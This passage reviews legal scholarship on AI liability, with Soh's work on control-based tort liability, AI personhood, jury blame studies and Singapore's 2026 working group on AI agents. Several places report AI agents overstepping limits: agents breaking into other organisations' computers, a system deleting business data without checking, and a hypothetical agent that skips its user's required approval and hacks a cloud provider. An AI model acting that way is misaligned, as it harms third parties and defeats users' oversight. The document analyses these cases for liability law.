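Soh wrote that "today's AI systems cannot act beyond what they are programmed to do". The reoffending program, for instance, could not propose a law to reduce violent crime. He also cited Sophia, a talking robot that made headlines in 2016 for agreeing to destroy humans but could only produce text. The journal accepted his article on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He limited it to AI systems then in use and development, and took no position on whether a machine with a real mind was possible.

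In 2026 people can buy agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes systems that search the web, write code and deploy another AI to complete part of a task. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computer systems that year. Any general-purpose chatbot will draft a law to reduce violent crime when asked.

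Whether this refutes Soh depends on what "programmed" means. If it means whatever the code and weights produce, his claim is true of agents, but it would be true of any software, whatever it did. If it means what the developers intended or foresaw, the claim is false. His statement that the same inputs always produce the same outputs is also out of date, because chatbots usually generate words partly at random, using probabilities the model computes.

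In his blog summary, Soh accepted that large language models were remarkably human-like in their outputs, but argued that their training data, code and deployment still dictated what they did. That explanation still holds for AI agents. Somebody trained the model, gave the agent a goal and a payment card, and decided whether it had to ask before spending money, though these may be different people. Agents also involve more people, since even whoever writes a web page can influence an agent that reads it.

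AI agents make it harder to argue that harm was foreseeable because people designed the system. Soh considered it "eminently foreseeable" that errors in building or deploying AI systems could cause harm. That is true in general, but negligence usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened. The developer of a shopping agent should expect some bad purchases, but may not expect the agent to break into another company's computers.

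Lawyers are already considering how to trace an agent's actions to people. In *When AI Speaks for Itself*, the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones suggests that courts could extend the Air Canada reasoning to defamation by AI agents. A company might count as the publisher of an agent's posts if it designs and controls the agent's safeguards, objectives and constraints. Users might also be liable if they give an agent objectives that make it more likely to defame somebody.

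### Personality and blame in later research

Few scholars have responded directly to Soh's article in print, but others have written about the same questions. Chesterman reached a similar conclusion about AI personality. He argued that states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so at present, because a carmaker could then direct victims to claim against the car, which would own nothing. To close the accountability gap, he would instead strengthen existing law with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm.

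In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, Rivers (2026) argued for giving legal personality to some AI systems, even though they presumably feel nothing. An autonomous weapon, for example, would owe a legal duty not to attack civilians because it works much like an employee of the military. Rivers would also reform product liability so that the law treated the weapon as both a product and a person.

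Rivers's argument is harder for Soh to answer. Soh had said that practical arguments for AI personality also assume that AI systems are too autonomous for existing law to handle. But Rivers's argument depends on the role the weapon fills, so describing the weapon as mathematics does not refute it. It requires autonomy only in the engineering sense, which Soh accepted that AI systems can have.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people assign blame for accidental harm involving generative AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two such cases each and to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. One juror put most of the blame on a system that had deleted a business's data "without checking with anyone first", and did not separately blame the company behind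 it. Another gave a system less fault because the company should have taught it better. Soh would call the first answer dispositionist and the second situationist.

The researchers then told the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could not bear any fault. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the system, the jurors moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. One juror had first given 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. With the system excluded, that juror raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%. Scaling up the remaining shares in proportion would account for part of the overall shift, but in 27% of responses the victim or user gained more than proportional scaling would give them.

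These results support Soh's warning that blaming a machine can help the company behind it, but they give less support to his explanation. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day blamed the system in the case only slightly more, and the difference could be due to chance. The survey did not measure whether they saw a mind in the systems they were judging, so his explanation could still be right. But nearly two thirds of the jurors never blamed the system, which suggests that the habit he described is far from universal.

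### Choosing a description for its consequences

Soh has since become less certain that one description of AI is correct. Soh (2025), in *AI characterisations and their legal implications*, gave three reasons why lawyers find AI systems hard to characterise. A system's characterisation depends on the observer's perspective, especially for an intangible technology. The field relies on inexact human metaphors. And characterising a system raises further difficult questions, such as how autonomous it is. Lawyers will therefore always have several plausible descriptions, and their choice affects who answers for harm. He urged regulators and judges to choose with the intended legal outcome in mind.

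This advice seems to conflict with the 2023 article, in which he criticised lawyers for using descriptions to reach the results they wanted and called for an account of AI "based on fact rather than fiction". The two positions are compatible if the facts rule out some descriptions, such as a sentient inventor, but leave others open, such as a tool, a product or a representative. A legislature can reasonably choose among those by their consequences, as it does when it treats a company as a person. Judges have less freedom because they are supposed to apply existing law. A judge who picks whichever description gives the desired result comes close to the motivated reasoning that Soh warned about.

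## Who should pay when automated vehicles and AI agents cause harm

In *Towards a control-centric account of tort liability for automated vehicles*, Soh (2021) first argued that people control what AI systems do. Soh held that existing tort law can deal with automated vehicles if courts stop looking for a driver and ask who controlled the risk.

### From driving to control

Lawyers call accident law driver-centric for two reasons. In countries that rely on negligence, the driver is usually the one held liable for a crash. Compulsory insurance also makes drivers the first people victims think of suing, possibly even when a manufacturing defect caused the crash. Britain required motorists to carry insurance in 1930 because victims kept winning expensive lawsuits against people who could not pay. Victims still had to prove that the driver was careless.

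Many scholars conclude that such a system will break down when nobody is driving. Soh replied that driving mattered only because it was a way of controlling the car. He quoted a 1919 American treatise that placed liability on whoever had "control" of a car's movements and, in some cases, on the driver's employer or the car's owner.

Lawyers and engineers use the word "control" differently. To an engineer, someone controls a car if turning the wheel changes its direction as expected, so no human controls it while software drives. In Soh's account, legal control is influence over the risk of harm that a thing poses, whether or not one physically steers it.

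His best support comes from employment law, where an employer can be vicariously liable, or responsible for a wrong its employee committed, even though employees think for themselves and often know the job better than the employer does. The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council*, where foster parents had abused a child. They ran their household without immediate supervision, but the council approved and inspected them and could remove the child. The court treated those powers as a significant degree of control and held the council liable.

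In *Perre v Apand*, an Australian case, a company supplied infected seed potatoes to one farm for an experiment. Western Australia's rules then barred potatoes grown on neighbouring farms, and the owners of those farms lost money. The court held that the company owed the neighbours a duty of care, partly because it controlled the experiment, even though it had not planted the seed or written the rules.

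These cases show that judges use "control" broadly, but they offer less guidance on what legal consequences control should have when the thing controlled is a machine. Vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and a car cannot commit one. In *Perre*, control helped establish that the company owed a duty, but the neighbours also needed to show that it had been careless.

### Manufacturers, developers, operators and users

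The driver of an ordinary car has both legal and physical control of it, but Soh found that legal control of an automated vehicle is spread over at least four groups. The manufacturer controls the risks from hardware, such as a laser sensor that misses a pedestrian. The software developer decides how much to train the driving system, how strictly to test it and whether to release it. The developer can influence the risk in these ways without understanding every step inside a neural network.

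Fleet operators, such as robotaxi companies, choose and monitor their vehicles and decide whether to put safety drivers in them. Soh noted that a company with safety drivers may be vicariously liable for their mistakes. It would be absurd if a less cautious company could escape liability by not using them. Users can have some control too. Tesla let customers choose how far the car could depart from the speed limit and how abruptly it changed lanes, with "Mad Max" as the most extreme setting.

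One lawsuit Soh discussed concerned a man named Huang, who was travelling on an American interstate highway in a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to the complaint, the car turned left out of its lane and drove into a concrete median. The driver of another car alleged in a separate lawsuit that the Tesla then bounced back into traffic and hit them.

Assuming the allegations were true, Soh worked through the elements of negligence. Tesla owed a duty of care if it could reasonably foresee that carelessness in building the system would hurt someone in Huang's position. It did not have to foresee a swerve into that particular median. To show carelessness, the victims might rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident. It requires three things:

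- nobody can explain the accident
- such accidents do not ordinarily happen without carelessness
- the defendant had exclusive control of the cause

Tesla would struggle on the second point because it would have to argue that a carefully built car might ordinarily drive into a median. Causation is harder to prove, since nobody may be able to show that more care would have prevented the crash. But courts have sometimes accepted proof that a defendant materially contributed to the harm or the risk, and they could divide damages among several careless parties on that basis.

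Autopilot still required a human to watch the road, so the accident is an imperfect guide to cars that need no supervision. Soh also left open how careful a reasonable developer or operator has to be. Many negligence cases would depend on the answer, which cannot be determined just by knowing who had control.

### The case for strict and no-fault liability

Soh limited his argument to fault-based systems. In New Zealand, Sweden and Quebec, people hurt in road accidents can claim from an insurance scheme without proving that anyone was at fault, so it may not matter who controlled the car.

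In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) proposed a no-fault scheme for the United States. It would begin once about a quarter of registered vehicles could drive themselves without a human ready to take over. Manufacturers would be responsible for all injuries arising from the operation of these vehicles. They would pay into a fund, and victims would claim from it instead of suing, with limited exceptions. Abraham and Rabin modeled the scheme on workers' compensation, which replaced most lawsuits over workplace injuries with payments regardless of fault. They think workers' compensation has done more for safety and compensated people better than tort law did.

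They accept that negligence law is workable while most cars have human drivers, but they object to what comes later, when victims would have to sue manufacturers over software defects. American courts often ask whether the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*, Rabin expects that test to become unhelpful as machine learning keeps revising the driving instructions, because judges and juries are poorly equipped to assess them. Soh's account of control does not remove this difficulty, because a court may know that the developer controlled the software and still be unable to tell whether a better version was possible.

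The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell also thinks fault-based rules will become largely irrelevant, but he rejects the usual alternative, strict manufacturer liability. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he argued that it would tend to leave accident risks the same as they would be with no liability.

For example, suppose two automated vehicles collide and each owner suffers $10,000 of harm. Without liability, each side bears $10,000. If each manufacturer must compensate the other car's owner and passes the cost on to its own customers, each side pays $10,000 and receives $10,000, so it is still $10,000 worse off. The accident cost $20,000 in total, but neither side has a reason to spend more than $10,000 to avoid it. Shavell would keep strict liability but require manufacturers to pay the damages to the state. Each side would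 then bear its own loss and pay for the other's, so it would face the full $20,000. Victims would presumably need their own insurance.

Strict liability can work within existing law. Keating (2024), in *Pouring New Wine into Old Skins*, suggested treating self-driving cars somewhat as the law treats trespassing animals. The car would be strictly liable for the accident, and the law would pass that liability on to a person or company, since responsibility cannot end with a machine. Keating shares Soh's view that existing law can handle the new technology, but would not require fault.

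Soh has moved some way towards these critics. In 2023 he suggested that situationism might support no-fault schemes financed by the people and companies that shape AI systems, because tracing everyone's contribution to an accident is expensive. The control argument is compatible with a no-fault fund, because a legislature has to decide who pays into the fund, and influence over the risk is a sensible basis for that decision.

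### People who supply the data

Training data also influence the risk, and often come from somebody other than the developer. In *Duties for datasets*, Soh (2023) asked whether dataset providers should owe a duty of care to people harmed by an AI system. His case studies were ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and OpenAI's GPT language models. He argued that placing every duty on the provider of the finished system gives too little protection, and that duties on dataset providers would encourage them to prepare data carefully.

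He thought a duty was more appropriate if the provider intended the data for a risky use, actively influenced the system's outputs, and published the data without safety restrictions or warnings. A company that sells street images for training automated vehicles, for example, would be a better candidate for a duty than someone who posts holiday photographs. Without such limits, a broad duty could discourage researchers from sharing data, and Soh is trying to encourage such sharing with his open legal database.

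He is also working on "Generative AI and Private Law Inquiry" with Lau Kwan Ho, who co-edited the book containing that chapter. They presented it at a workshop in July 2025, and Soh still listed it as work in progress in May 2026.

### Singapore's working group on AI agents

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and companies to discuss harm caused by AI agents. The group included Soh, Chesterman and employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI. IMDA's resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), does not attribute views to individual members, so none of its arguments can safely be credited to Soh.

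Most members thought that judges could handle many cases with contract law and negligence, adapting both where necessary. Companies can divide the risks among themselves in advance by contract. But a stranger harmed by the agent generally cannot enforce those contracts, and a company with more bargaining power can use disclaimers to push the risk onto consumers. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects such broad disclaimers to face scrutiny and perhaps fail if challenged.

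Singapore's courts have already had to examine the people responsible for a machine's actions. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch caused trading programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. One side wanted to cancel the trades, arguing that the other had known of the mistake. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an obvious error. The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may do things its programmer never considered.

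### Alice's assistant

The group tested the law on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. In its terms, Y warns that the agent may act unexpectedly and makes users responsible for what it does. Alice instructs the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action. She later tells it to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs personal details that she keeps with a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance, so it breaks into Z's computer system to get them. Z loses money through further downtime, and other customers' documents become public, which leads to identity theft.

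The members generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies or by Alice could foreseeably cause damage. They were less sure that Z could show a close enough relationship with any of these parties to be owed a duty of care, because the same reasoning might create a duty to the whole world. Some members suggested that control over how an agent is built and used could make the relationship close enough.

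Soh has not published an analysis of Alice's case. The table applies his control test to it, and the assessments are not his.

| Party | Influence over the risk | Legal control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model and could test whether it obeyed instructions and avoided illegal acts | Strong, but mostly before the agent went into use |
| Browser tool provider | Supplied the tool that carried out the agent's clicks and typing | Weak, unless it could have blocked the break-in |
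| Company Y | Combined the model and tools, and decided which actions needed approval | Strong |
| Alice | Chose the task, gave access to her details and told the agent to ask first | Some, which she used to reduce the risk |
| Z | Secured its own system and scheduled the maintenance | Over its own defences, but not over the agent |

The test therefore points to the model developer and Company Y. Y would be in a weak position if it had relied on the model to follow Alice's instructions when it could have added a lock requiring her approval. But if both companies took reasonable care, which the group thought possible, Z's negligence claim would fail however much control they had.

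Z's claim is also harder to win than a car accident victim's because Z's loss is purely financial, and courts are more cautious about compensating such losses than physical injury. *Perre* shows that control can sometimes overcome that caution. But the farmers there were neighbours whom the company could have identified in advance, whereas Alice's agent might have broken into almost any company's system.

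### Whether unforeseeable conduct defeats a claim

Negligence requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Singapore's High Court has endorsed this principle.

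Some of the group's reasoning applied this to AI agents. A company that deploys a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other people's accounts, but it should expect that the agent could lose people money. The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the harm. In Alice's case, "financial loss" was foreseeable, but "loss from a break-in at a company that Alice's agent was supposed to use normally" may not have been.

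Members also suggested that, because developers know agents behave unpredictably, they can foresee that something unexpected will happen. Soh had made a similar argument about automated vehicles in 2021. The argument is stronger for cars, whose main risk is physical injury, than for general-purpose agents, which can cause many types of harm. But particular harms become easier to foresee once they have happened, so after the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, a developer would find it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

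### Whether victims can prove who was at fault

The group disagreed about how much harder agents make proof. Some members thought courts could manage, as they do with other complicated technology. Others thought it nearly impossible for a victim to identify what went wrong, because the cause might be the training data, the model, the tools or the user's instructions. In Alice's case, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had considered asking her but decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up. This record may be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's account of its reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached a decision.

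Soh's suggestion of *res ipsa loquitur* helps less here than with cars. The rule requires exclusive control, but his main argument is that several parties share control. He answered that a carmaker or developer may still have exclusive control over the risk of a software malfunction if nobody has modified or neglected the system since its sale. Company Y's agent combined one company's model with another's browser tool and acted on Alice's instructions, so Z would have trouble showing that any one of them had exclusive control.

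Legislatures could shift some of this burden. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume a causal link in some fault-based claims. In February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. According to IMDA, the EU's revised product liability rules, which require a defect but no proof of fault, will cover AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. They let courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases, but only individuals can claim, so a company like Z could not. Singapore's product liability laws do not cover losses arising from AI, and the group advised against extending them without further study.

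### Whether strict liability weakens the incentive to take care

Some members feared that strict liability would make users careless and would treat companies that test their agents thoroughly the same as those that don't. The concern about users is reasonable, since Alice would have less reason to write her own safeguards if a company paid for every accident.

The concern about companies is weaker. A strictly liable company pays for all the harm its agents cause, so it saves money by preventing harm. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm would save it $2 million. Under negligence, the company has the same incentive only if victims can prove that leaving out the safeguard was careless, and the company holds most of the evidence they need.

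Fault-based liability can also have little effect in practice. Abraham and Rabin pointed out that a negligent driver's main cost is usually a later rise in insurance premiums. Shavell's model is a more serious challenge to strict liability, but the payments in the collision example offset each other because both sides own automated vehicles. Z had no agent in the break-in, so a payment to Z would not be offset in the same way. These arguments are theoretical, and evidence is lacking on how AI companies would respond to either rule.

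Some members worried that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market, so they discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or capping the amount. A cap would make the liability easier to insure, but that rule would give companies no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.
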